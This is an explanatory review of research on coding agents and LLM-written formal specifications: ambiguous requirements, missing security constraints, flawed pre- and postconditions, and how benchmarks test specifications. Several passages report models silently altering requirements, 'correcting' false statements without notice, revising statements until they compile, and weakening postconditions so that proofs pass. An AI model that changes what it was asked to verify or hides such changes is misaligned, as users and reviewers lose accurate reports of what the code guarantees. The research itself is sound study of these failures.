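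Coding agents sometimes disclose how they have decided to handle an unclear requirement if asked at the right moment. The method in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) prompts the agent, just before it writes code, to report where it concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the task states. One agent had decided that new data could overwrite a structured field, and said this was because the requirement was ambiguous on the point. Other work tries to improve clarifying questions. On the ClarifyCodeBench benchmark, the method in *CONTRA* identified more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

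### Security that the requirement does not mention

People who ask for a feature rarely add that attackers must not be able to abuse it. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested how agents handle this omission. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code and asked six agents to rewrite it from a specification that described only what the code should do. Repeating this at three scales, from single functions to large parts of a repository, gave 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

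Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the agent, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and resisted the attack. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. In one task, the program had to read uploaded YAML files. Kimi K3 used the library's default loader, which lets an attacker use an uploaded file to create objects of their choosing on the server. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

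Every task comes from code where human programmers had made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so these rates do not apply to average code. On shorter tasks, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of working programs from four open-weight models failed a security test.

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. So several models could write defences that they left out until they were asked for secure code. In a more explicit example from *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a model wrote insecure code and added a comment saying that it was highly insecure for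 a real application.

An agent that takes its conventions from the surrounding code will also pick up the bad ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote less secure code next to insecure files and more secure code next to secure ones.

### Would a stronger model guess right?

Newer models have overtaken most of those in these experiments, and flawed requirements might matter less to them if they guess better. Some evidence supports this. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found errors in 5.5% of the claims agents made about the task while working on repositories, compared with about 14% of their claims about the code and the effects of changes. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asks for code to "organize" a list. CodeLlama-70B sorts it in ascending order without comment, while the newer GPT-5 Coder asks whether the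 user means sorting, and in which order.

Security has improved more slowly than function. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 feature requests that did not mention the security risks involved. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent produced working code for 57% of the requests, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. On the same benchmark, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, in a different agent, reached 93% and 28.5% on these two measures. The share of working solutions that were also secure therefore rose only from about 21% to 31%.

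How much a code generator can improve at guessing depends on where the missing answer can be found. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells an agent to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has a specific intent they did not state. Even when only one answer is right, convention may supply it. For example, users don't want an uploaded file to take over the server, so a model can learn to use the safe loader without knowing anything about the particular user.

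A model cannot tell from convention what counts as a quick pit stop, or whether a repeated ticket number means a forgery. A stronger model can find the answer if it is in the repository, but not if only the user knows it. Better knowledge of convention may even make the error more consistent. If most people who ask to remove duplicates want to keep one copy, a model that has learned this well will keep one every time, which gives the wrong list to a box office that wants all copies removed.

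Wu and colleagues' results follow this division fairly closely. Agents did best at preventing memory errors, which usually takes a routine check in the code, and produced working, secure code in 34% of those attempts. On tasks that required them to avoid disclosing information, they succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, and the added sentence about security helped little. Wu and colleagues attribute this to policies missing from the specification, such as which data a response may reveal. Some of those policies are conventions that a security expert would apply without being told, so better models should close part of the gap. But others, such as whether a sales partner may see customers' phone numbers, are for the company to decide.

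A model can still learn to recognise ambiguous or incomplete requirements. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for questions that targeted a real gap. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on repository tasks.

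## In what ways do LLM-written formal specifications go wrong?

A model can write a correct program for a task and still specify the task wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve in Python 153 of 187 contest problems for which it had written a faulty formal specification. Part of the reason may be that a specification has to state which inputs are valid, while a program can assume its input is valid.

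Verification tools catch some specification errors immediately. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) counted 1,652 errors in 354 functions that failed to verify with model-written specifications in VeriFast, a verifier for C and Java. Of these errors, 381 were in preconditions, postconditions or the definitions they rely on. More than half of the 381 made the proof fail, for example because a check on array bounds was missing. Other errors produce no error message, because the specification compiles, reads sensibly and differs from the requirement in a single condition.

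### Missing input assumptions

Ye and colleagues print several faulty specifications that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote for the tasks in *VERINA*. One task gives two lists of numbers. For each number in the first list, the program must find that number in the second list and return the next greater number after it, or -1 if there is none. The requirement adds that neither list contains repeats and that every number in the first list also occurs in the second. The reference precondition states all of this. The one from o4-mini was:

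```
precondition:   True
```

It therefore accepts [1, 1] as the first list and [1, 2] as the second, which the requirement rules out. The task is not well defined when numbers repeat, because in [1, 2, 1, 3] the next greater number is 2 for the first 1 and 3 for the second.

If the precondition is just "True", a correct program that relies on each number occurring only once may fail verification. A caller that accidentally passes a list with repeats also gets no error, because every call satisfies the precondition.

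On *VERINA*'s harder problems, some models tended to leave out input assumptions. The preconditions o4-mini wrote were too permissive in 16.3% of attempts and too restrictive in only 0.3%. For OpenAI's o3, the rates were 12.4% and 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.0 did not show this tendency, with rates of 1.5% and 2.7%.

*VerusEval* gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Of the contracts that had passed verification, 3,765 failed at least one part of a comparison with reference contracts. The failures suggested that the precondition was too permissive in 51% of these contracts and too restrictive in 16%. They do not confirm an error, because the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. A more permissive precondition can also be legitimate, since the code in these cases had been proved to handle the extra inputs.

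### Missing output constraints

Another *VERINA* task is to add two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order, so that [2, 1] stands for 12. The postcondition from o4-mini amounts to this, where "value" reads a list as a number:

```
postcondition:  result is not empty
                value(result) = value(a) + value(b)
                every digit in result is below 10
```

The reference specification also forbids leading zeros, except when the result is zero. Without that condition, [2, 1, 0], which stands for 012, is an acceptable way to write 12. A program that adds a place for a carried digit even when there is nothing to carry would pass verification. Its arithmetic would be right, but later code that compared [2, 1] with [2, 1, 0] would treat equal numbers as different.

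In a more serious example from *VerusEval*, the function must return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated contract requires the result to have the minimum length, but doesn't require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract accepts [9]. A program could therefore return a list of invented numbers with the right length and still pass verification.

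In both examples, the model specified the main requirement, the sum or the shortest length, but left out a condition that a reader would take for granted. Human-written specifications can have the same gap. The reference contract for one *VerusEval* task, finding the minimum of an array, did not require the minimum to be in the array, although all 11 verified contracts that models generated for the task did.

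### Boundary cases

A task in *VERINA* asks for the k most frequent numbers in a list, where k is at most the number of distinct values. The model o4-mini wrote "less than" instead of "at most". This excludes inputs where a user asks for all the distinct values, such as the list [5] with k = 1, so a program could wrongly return nothing for those inputs and would still verify.

A single oversight can also make a postcondition both too permissive and too restrictive. In one example, the task is to return the smallest single-digit prime that divides a number n, or 0 if there is none. The reference specification also requires 0 when n = 0, but the generated postcondition has no separate rule for that case. Because every prime divides 0, the postcondition rejects the required answer, 0, and accepts 2, which is mathematically defensible but not what the task calls for.

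### Properties that are true by definition

A specification of a whole system usually contains a model of how the system behaves and a list of properties that should always hold. A tool then searches the model for a case where a property fails. If a property only restates how the model was defined, the tool cannot find such a case.

Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, found this fault in a public project with AI-written specifications. One of them is in Alloy, a language for describing systems and checking them for counterexamples. It describes when a computer may import a snapshot of data from elsewhere. In plain words:

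```
canImport:   the policy allows unsigned imports,
             or the snapshot's "signed" flag is true

check 1:     if the policy forbids unsigned imports
             and the flag is false, then not canImport
check 2:     if the flag is true, then canImport
```

canImport is defined as true when the policy allows unsigned imports or the flag is true. The first check is that canImport is false when neither condition holds, and the second is that canImport is true when the flag is true. Both follow from the meaning of "or", whatever the two conditions are, so at most they would catch a mistake in the definition of canImport.

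Both checks miss a more important gap. Each snapshot in the model also has a set of signatures, but canImport never reads it. A snapshot with the flag set and no signatures passes both checks, and so would a program that relied on the flag without checking signatures. The project's author had evidently not run the checks, because the file lacks a line it needs to compile.

The same project has a specification in TLA+, a language for concurrent and distributed systems. When a malicious payload arrives, one step of the model sets "gadgetDetected" to true and the decision to "block". The property "NoExploitAllowed" requires the decision to be "block" whenever "gadgetDetected" is true. Checking this property could reveal a step that fails to update one of the two variables. But the model assumes that detection succeeds, so the check would not expose a scanner that misses half of all malicious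 payloads.

Wayne calls these "obvious properties" and considers them useful for checking that a model behaves as expected. Wayne thinks most of the value of formal methods comes from subtler properties, which fail because of concurrency or because a mistake causes harm only several steps later. Wayne reports seeing the problem in almost every AI-written specification, but this is an impression from reading public projects and working with clients, not a count.

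Experts seem to get better results. Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier, used AI to write a specification of a storage system with the property that a read never returns an older version than one already committed. Checking this means comparing each read with every earlier commit, which could well expose a timing error. Huang's skill may explain the difference, but so may the complete specification the system already had in another language. But Wayne and a client could not get Claude to write a good liveness property (one stating that something must eventually happen), even with explicit instructions. Wayne dates these judgements to March 2026 and suggests they might be obsolete by June. Several generations of models have appeared since.

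### Silent correction

When a requirement contains an error, a model may correct it during translation without reporting the change. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in mathematics, using systems that translate steps of reasoning into Lean. They use the term "silent correction" for cases where a false statement is given a true formal translation.

One of their examples starts from a correct step. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave it to Kimina, a model fine-tuned to write Lean. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, print the result:

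```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. The powers of 3 with natural exponents are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5, so the hypothesis is impossible. Anything follows from an impossible hypothesis, so Lean would accept a proof that 3^(x+2) is 51, or a million. The theorem is therefore vacuous, like a specification whose precondition can never be met. When Kimina translated the correct version, it made x a real number, as it should have.

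To measure how often this happens, Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors and split them into 12,784 steps. A language model then changed each step slightly to make it false. A panel of three models, which seems to have included the one that made the changes, judged that this had worked for 97.8% of the steps. Human reviewers who checked a sample largely agreed. Eight systems translated both versions of every step, and an automatic prover tried to prove each translation or its negation. The translation of a false step counts as a silent correction if the prover proves it. If the prover can prove neither the translation nor its negation, the step does not count, so the method tends to underestimate the problem. It also misses translations that change the meaning of a step but not its truth.

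All four fine-tuned systems often corrected false steps silently. Goedel was the best of the four at translating true steps but also had the highest rate of silent correction. The other four systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen Plus, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, are general-purpose models and had much lower rates. They are also far larger than the fine-tuned systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Cornish and colleagues still consider fine-tuning the likely cause, because the fine-tuned systems learned from examples that lead to correct proofs.

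The same thing could happen with programs. Suppose a user asks for a converter that multiplies miles by 1.852. A model might take this for a mistake and write 1.609 into the postcondition. But 1.852 is the right figure for nautical miles, which may be what the user meant. The code would verify against the altered number, and the user would get no warning of the change.

However, these rates do not apply to program specifications. Cornish and colleagues suggest extending their method to them but have not done so. Impossible preconditions also seem rare in ordinary contracts. In *VerusEval*, only 104 of 7,081 verified contracts (1.5%) were provably vacuous for any reason, though its tasks, unlike those in *FaithformBench*, did not contain deliberate errors.

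### A familiar specification instead of the requested one

A specification can also be correct but describe the wrong system. Etcd is a database that keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which agree on changes through a published protocol called Raft. The SysMoBench benchmark team asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of Etcd's version of Raft. Their SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, reports that the result passed the syntax check and ran in the standard checking tool, but was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and contained very little that was particular to Etcd.

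*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to expose such substitutions. It covers 11 real systems, from simple locks to distributed databases. The benchmark first checks whether a specification compiles and runs. It then checks whether the specification allows the behaviour recorded from the real system, and finally whether it satisfies the safety and liveness properties expected of that system.

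For Etcd, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on syntax and 7.69% on conformance when it worked directly from the source code. SIGOPS reports that newer models, across all 11 systems, scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the expected properties. Gemini 3.1 scored highest on the expected properties, at 81%.

Conformance testing found two errors in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, another distributed system. One is in how it models leader election. Each ZooKeeper server stores one vote from every other server and replaces it when a new vote arrives, but the specification adds new votes to a set and keeps the old ones. With five servers, a candidate needs three votes. If candidate A has two current votes and a third from a server that has since switched to B, the specification could count three votes for A where ZooKeeper counts two. It would then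 allow an election result that ZooKeeper would not produce.

The other error makes the specification too restrictive. When a server receives a message from a later, higher-numbered election round, the real code first raises the server's own round number and then processes the message. The specification disables this step whenever the message has the higher number, so a server in round 1 can never handle a message from round 2, which happens in every real election. A tool that searches the specification for bugs would never examine those situations, so a clean result would not be evidence that they are free of bugs.

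The researchers attribute both errors to recall. Keeping every vote as evidence is a common pattern in textbooks, and the models have seen nearly every TLA+ example online. Recall explains the Etcd case well, because the text Claude appears to have recalled can be identified. For other systems, it is harder to tell whether recall or difficulty caused the low scores, because models scored well on simple locks and poorly on systems with longer and more complicated code.

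In these experiments, LLMs describe existing systems, not programs yet to be written. The same substitution could still affect code generation if a user wants a well-known design with one change. A model that reproduces the standard design would leave the change out of the specification, and the generated code would then lack it too.

Better tools may have solved much of this problem for existing systems. The SysMoBench researchers report that coding agents that can explore a repository, such as Claude Code and Codex, are already strong at this work. Their own agent, Specula, achieves full scores for conformance and expected properties on all current tasks. Because the same team built the agent and the benchmark, tests on other systems would be more informative. The conformance tests also need a running system, so they can't be used when the specification is written before the code.

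### Repair loops and the pressure to succeed

Most specification-writing agents revise their work until a tool accepts it. This removes syntax errors, but it can also change the meaning. The clearest evidence comes from *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that translates university students' proofs into Lean. Experts reviewed the translations from 23 study sessions and found that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so misrepresentation was about 11 times as likely when the step was incorrect.

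In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that gave two matrices mismatched dimensions. Lean rejects such a statement even as something to be proved. The model kept revising the statement until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake, although the model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Some of the other misrepresented steps were vague, and the system turned them into stronger claims than the student had made.

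LeanSide uses separate components to write these statements and to prove them, so the need to compile was enough to cause the corrections. A similar conflict can arise in a program specification. Suppose a requirement forbids orders above a customer's limit, but the database stores limits as "silver" or "gold". A comparison between a price and the word "gold" will not compile. An agent that must produce a specification that compiles may invent an amount for each level when it should report that the amounts are missing.

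Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but some of the figures in *VerusEval* are consistent with it. The study ran GPT-4o in two systems, AutoVerus and StarVerus, which had to write a contract and a proof that existing code met it. Verus accepted 77.0% of the results from AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus contracts had a postcondition that every output satisfies, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. The pressure to finish a proof may not be the only cause, because AutoVerus was originally a tool for proving contracts that someone else had written, and the researchers adapted it to write its own.

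The examples an agent can test against also matter. Agarwal and colleagues told their agents that a specification must reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs, but the three sample cases they provided for each problem contained only valid inputs and correct outputs. A specification that accepted everything would have passed all three.

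## How is a specification tested before code exists, and how often do LLM-written ones pass?

A specification can be tested before any code exists by checking it against example inputs and outputs. A faithful specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

One of the tasks from Ye and colleagues is to remove the element at position k from an array s, counting positions from zero. Their reference specification is:

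```
precondition:   k < length(s)

postcondition:  length(result) = length(s) - 1
                result[i] = s[i]       for every i before k
                result[i] = s[i + 1]   for every later i in result
```

For s = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the four kinds of test look like this:

| Test | Example | Right verdict | Fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | k = 4 | precondition accepts | precondition too restrictive |
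| Invalid input | k = 5 | precondition rejects | precondition too permissive |
| Right output | k = 2, result [1, 2, 4, 5] | postcondition accepts | postcondition too restrictive |
| Wrong output | k = 2, result [1, 2, 4, 4] | postcondition rejects | postcondition too permissive |

If a model writes "k < length(s) - 1", the test with k = 4 exposes the mistake. If it writes "k <= length(s)", the test with k = 5 does.

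One wrong output is rarely enough to test a postcondition. The result [1, 2, 4, 4] breaks only the last condition, so a postcondition without the length condition would still reject it and pass the test. The benchmark therefore also includes [1, 2, 4], which breaks only the length condition, and [2, 2, 4, 5], which breaks only the condition on earlier elements.

### Making wrong outputs

Programmers often record correct outputs in ordinary tests. Wrong outputs usually have to come from elsewhere, and the standard source is mutation, making small changes to something correct. The approach goes back to nl2postcond (2023), which checked whether a specification accepted a correct program and rejected buggy versions of it.

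Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tests a specification without a program by changing each test's output directly. The method flips booleans, raises or lowers integers by a random amount from 1 to 10, puts a random character at the end of a string or in place of an existing one, and removes an element from an array or adds a random one. Each test yields up to five changed outputs, and the specification's score is the share of them that it rejects.

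A changed output can still be correct. If the task is to return any even number from the list [2, 4], adding 2 to the correct answer 2 gives 4, which is also correct. A faithful specification would accept 4 and lose part of its score. This is one reason to report the fraction of changed outputs that a specification rejects, rather than require it to reject all of them.

To test specifications in the proof assistant Rocq, Yang and colleagues' method, COINS, starts with a correct program and introduces bugs into it. Some bugs come from swapping operators, such as plus for minus or "less than" for "greater than or equal to", and a language model adds subtler ones. When the altered program and the original disagree on an input, COINS uses the altered program's answer as an example of a wrong output. These outputs resemble real programming mistakes more closely than random changes do, but the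 method needs a correct program, which a new project doesn't have.

### Running a logical specification

A program can evaluate a simple assertion directly, but many logical specifications can't be run in any obvious way. They may make a claim about infinitely many values, or state that some value exists without saying how to find it. Verifiers reason about such statements without evaluating them, so testers need another way to check a single case.

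Lahiri's answer, symbolic testing, is to give the case to the verifier. The tester replaces the body of the function with two lines that fix the input and return the output from the test. In simplified Dafny, a test for a function that finds the elements two arrays share looks like this:

```
method SharedElements(a, b) returns (result)
    ensures  (the postcondition under test)
{
    assume a = [3, 4, 5, 6] and b = [5, 7, 4, 10];
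    result := [4, 5];
}
```

If Dafny verifies this, the postcondition accepts [4, 5]. The tester then puts a wrong output such as [6] in the last line, and verification should fail.

A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a verifier can also fail to prove a true statement. Lahiri tries the changed outputs only after Dafny has accepted every correct one. Lahiri conjectures that, because the two proofs differ in a single value, Dafny could probably prove the changed output too if the postcondition allowed it. A failure therefore strongly suggests that the postcondition rejects the changed output.

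The verifier can also fail to confirm correct outputs. To prove from the definition that 97 is prime, it must check every possible divisor up to 96, and an automatic solver may not try them all without help. Symbolic testing worked on only 64 of 153 Dafny specifications, partly because of such problems and partly because of simple faults in how the tool read its files.

Dafny also allows a test that needs no wrong outputs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses test methods that call the function and assert the expected result. Dafny checks the assertion using only the function's contract, so it fails if the contract also allows a different answer. Lahiri considered a similar check but rejected it because it fails a correct specification whenever a task has several right answers. For example, a function can return the shared elements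 4 and 5 as [4, 5] or [5, 4], so a faithful contract guarantees neither order.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by turning specifications into programs. Verus has a feature, exec_spec, that translates part of its specification language into ordinary Rust. For example, a condition on "every i from 0 to n" becomes a loop that checks each i. The original feature handled only simple types and conditions on one variable at a time. The researchers extended it to sets, maps and conditions on several variables, as long as each variable has a limited range.

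For each test, the evaluator uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the case, and then that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator runs the translated specification, which returns true or false unless it crashes or takes too long. For the two best models, running the specification settled a large share of the postcondition tests.

A faithful specification counts as a failure if exec_spec cannot translate it. But for at least 86% of the tasks, some model wrote a specification that translated and passed every test, so the translation requirement made at most 14% of the tasks impossible.

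COINS relies on proofs instead. It inserts a test's input and output into the specification, which leaves a statement about particular values. A language model then writes a proof of that statement, and Rocq checks it. For sort_third, the task of sorting every third element, the proof must show, among other things, that one particular list is a rearrangement of another. This is much easier than proving a claim about all lists.

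A completed proof is conclusive, but a missing one may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the model is poor at proofs. When the output is right, COINS counts a missing proof against the specification. When the output is wrong, COINS penalizes the specification only if the model proves that the specification accepts that output. A weak prover therefore makes specifications look too restrictive and fails to detect some that are too permissive.

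### The "common elements" example

Lahiri's best-known case is the function that finds shared elements. GPT-4 had written a postcondition for it, along with code that Dafny verified:

```
for every x:  if x is in result, then x is in a and x is in b
result contains no repeated elements
```

Expert reviewers had given the postcondition their top label, "strong". Both of its conditions hold for the right answer, [4, 5], and the first rules out [6], because 6 is in only one of the arrays. But the postcondition also accepts the incomplete answers [4] and [5], because it does not require every shared element to appear in the result. As a result, it rejected only 60% of the changed outputs.

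Lahiri later pointed out that even the empty list satisfies it. An empty result contains no x, so the first condition has nothing to check, and it has no repeats either. A program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. To correct the postcondition, the implication has to become an equivalence:

```
for every x:  x is in result  if and only if  x is in a and x is in b
```

This version rejects [4], because 5 is in both arrays but missing from the result. It accepts the empty list only when the arrays share no elements.

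Mutation revealed weaknesses in at least two more specifications that reviewers had labelled strong. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference. For [1, 5], it would accept 100 as well as the correct answer, 4. In most of the 64 cases, though, the scores agreed with the reviewers' labels.

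The correct outputs also helped clarify ambiguous wording. When asked to specify the removal of duplicates, GPT-4 assumed that one copy of each number should stay, but the tests showed that all copies of a repeated number should be removed. Some of the tests were wrong, however. One correct specification failed because someone copying the tests from Python had entered 25 as the cube of 5.

### Verus-SpecGym: tests from programming contests

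Verus-SpecGym contains 581 specification-writing tasks, all from the contest site Codeforces. The site's official tests supply valid inputs and correct outputs. Most of the cases that a specification should reject come from "hacks", inputs that competitors submit to break one another's programs.

Codeforces first checks whether a hack is a valid input. An invalid hack becomes a test that the precondition must reject. If the hack is valid, the site runs the targeted program on it and judges the output, which the benchmark then uses as a right or wrong example. The wrong outputs come from programs that people had expected to work. The site's judge can accept more than one right answer, so this method also avoids the main weakness of random changes.

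One task gives a list of stick lengths and guarantees that four of them form a rectangle. One hack lists five sticks, all of different lengths. This input has the right format but breaks the guarantee, so a faithful precondition must reject it. Agarwal and colleagues discarded hacks that were merely malformed, such as one with the word "hello" in place of a number. On average, each task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

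Six models ran as agents with access to Verus and its documentation, on a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. A specification passed only if it gave the correct result on every test.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests that it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
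| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The last column shows how the models would have scored on valid inputs and correct outputs alone. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored close to Gemini. Also testing invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered its score by 19 percentage points, because many of its specifications were too permissive.

One of those specifications was for a task of splitting all the whole numbers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1. To enforce the common-factor condition, GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. For the numbers 3 to 6, one competitor's program paired 4 with 5 and 3 with 6, and the specification accepted this even though 3 divides both 3 and 6. Changing one number in a correct answer could not have exposed this fault, because the new number would either lie outside the range or appear twice,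 and the specification already ruled out both.

The weaker models' specifications often failed because they did not compile. This was less common for GPT-5.3-Codex. Of its 245 failed specifications, 54 did not compile. The other 191, about a third of all the specifications it wrote, compiled but gave at least one wrong verdict. When asked to judge those 191, the same model approved 49.

Failures were more common on harder tasks but also occurred on easy ones. Gemini passed about 90% of the easiest tasks and 50% of the hardest, although the hardest group had few tasks.

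Results on the same task also varied between attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted all 581 tasks three times and passed 56% to 58% of them each time. It passed 75.6% of the tasks at least once, but only 34.8% all three times. A user could benefit from the extra attempts only with a good set of tests to identify the right specification.

### How many tests are enough?

A small set of tests makes specifications look better than they are. Suppose that a faulty specification passes P of T available tests, and that a tester draws k of them at random. The chance of catching the fault is

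```
1 - C(P, k) / C(T, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the specification passes 76 of 80 tests, three random tests catch the fault 14% of the time, ten catch it 42% of the time and forty catch it 94% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues used this formula to estimate how each model would have scored with fewer tests. Every specification passes with no tests, but scores fell steeply over the first few tests in each group and changed little after about 25 to 50. Scores took longest to level off on tests of whether a specification accepts correct outputs, probably because those tests cover more kinds of unusual cases.

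The levelling off shows that more tests of the same kind would find few new faults. A different kind of test might find some, so the 77.8% for Gemini may include unfaithful specifications. The figure may also leave out a few faithful ones that exec_spec could not translate.

### Is writing a specification harder than writing the code?

GPT-5.3-Codex could write correct Python for most of the tasks it had specified wrongly. The comparison leaves out the tasks it specified correctly, so it does not show how much harder specification is overall. Agarwal and colleagues also limited the comparison to tasks with exactly one right output for each input, because simple output tests would fail a program that gave a different valid answer.

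Ye and colleagues compared how well models write code and specifications for all 189 Lean tasks in VERINA. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten general-purpose models they tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, with one attempt at each. Both were correct for 41.2% of the tasks. If the two were independent, the expected figure would be 38%, so a model that can code a task is apparently only slightly more likely to specify it correctly. Giving models the reference code barely improved their specifications and sometimes made them worse.

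To score a specification, VERINA first tries to prove that it agrees with the reference specification. Current provers often fail at this, so VERINA then compares the two on stored test cases and, where necessary, on randomly generated values. A typical task has 5 cases that a correct specification should accept and 12 that it should reject. That is far fewer than in Verus-SpecGym, so some faulty specifications may have passed.

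### COINS: when the prover limits the score

COINS produced much lower scores on tasks that should be easier. It uses the 164 problems in HumanEval, which ask for short functions that models have long been able to write. Yang and colleagues gave six models each problem's description and a correct Python solution, and asked them for a specification in Rocq. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six, then tried to prove the test cases.

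| Specifications written by | Compiled | Passed the first test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 60.98% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 46.34% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 45.12% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 12.20% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 15.24% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 4.27% | 1.22% |
| Human experts | not reported | 75.61% | 30.49% |

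Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving wrote and reviewed the specifications in the last row, one for each problem, yet Gemini could prove all the test cases for only 30.49% of them. The other 70% are very unlikely to be wrong. The best model's 28.05% is therefore close to the highest score one could expect from this prover, and is a poor measure of how many of that model's specifications were faithful.

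The number of tests explains part of the problem. Each HumanEval problem has an average of 756 correct outputs, and the prover has to succeed on all of them. If it had an independent 99.9% chance on each, it would complete the whole set for only 47% of correct specifications. The attempts are not actually independent, since the model adapts its proof of the first test to the others, but a single failed proof still fails the whole set. Large numbers often cause these failures. Rocq builds its basic natural numbers up from zero one step at a time, so a test with a large value can exhaust the stack even when the specification is correct.

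Some of the failures were real. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus had to specify a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. Its specification compiled, but it required every position of the returned string to come no later than every position of a longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], "a" is at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 to be no greater than 0, which no answer can satisfy.

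No specification that passed on the right outputs was then shown to accept a wrong one. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which pass so many tests are usually precise, since simple tasks leave little room for ones that are too permissive. The evidence for this is weak. Even a postcondition that is just the word "true" accepts every right output, and the test with wrong outputs used only ten per problem and counted one only if the prover managed to show that the specification accepts it. In Verus-SpecGym, where rejection does not depend on a model's proof, a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should have also accepted something they should have rejected.

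### CLEVER: when the reference is wrong

The lowest scores are on *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adapts 161 HumanEval problems to Lean. It scores specifications by proof rather than test cases. A model must write a specification and then prove that it is logically equivalent to a hidden one written by a human expert. The model must also write code and prove that the code meets the expert's specification.

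The original experiment used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, some with a separate proof-finding tool. The best configuration proved its specification equivalent for 3 of the 161 problems, and no configuration completed the whole process for more than one problem. A faithful specification could still fail if the model could not prove the equivalence within the ten-minute limit.

A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with coding agents that could use Lean's tools. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent produced a specification that compiled for every problem, whereas many of the specifications in COINS had failed to compile. The table combines each agent's results over two or more runs.

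| Model | Judged a valid reading of the requirement | Proved equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% |

Proof was no longer the main difficulty. The agents often reported that no proof was possible because the expert's specification was wrong, and the audit found arguable errors in the expert's specifications for 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In another 13 problems, the expert's specification was sound, but the agent had followed a different defensible reading of the requirement.

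Claude's specifications matched the reference on 81.3% of the 80 problems whose reference the audit found sound, which is probably a better guide to its ability than 41.6%. The 98.8% figure is less certain because it depends on the agents' own judgement that a specification was valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's results, but neither they nor CLEVER's creators confirmed every specification independently.

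### Why the benchmarks disagree

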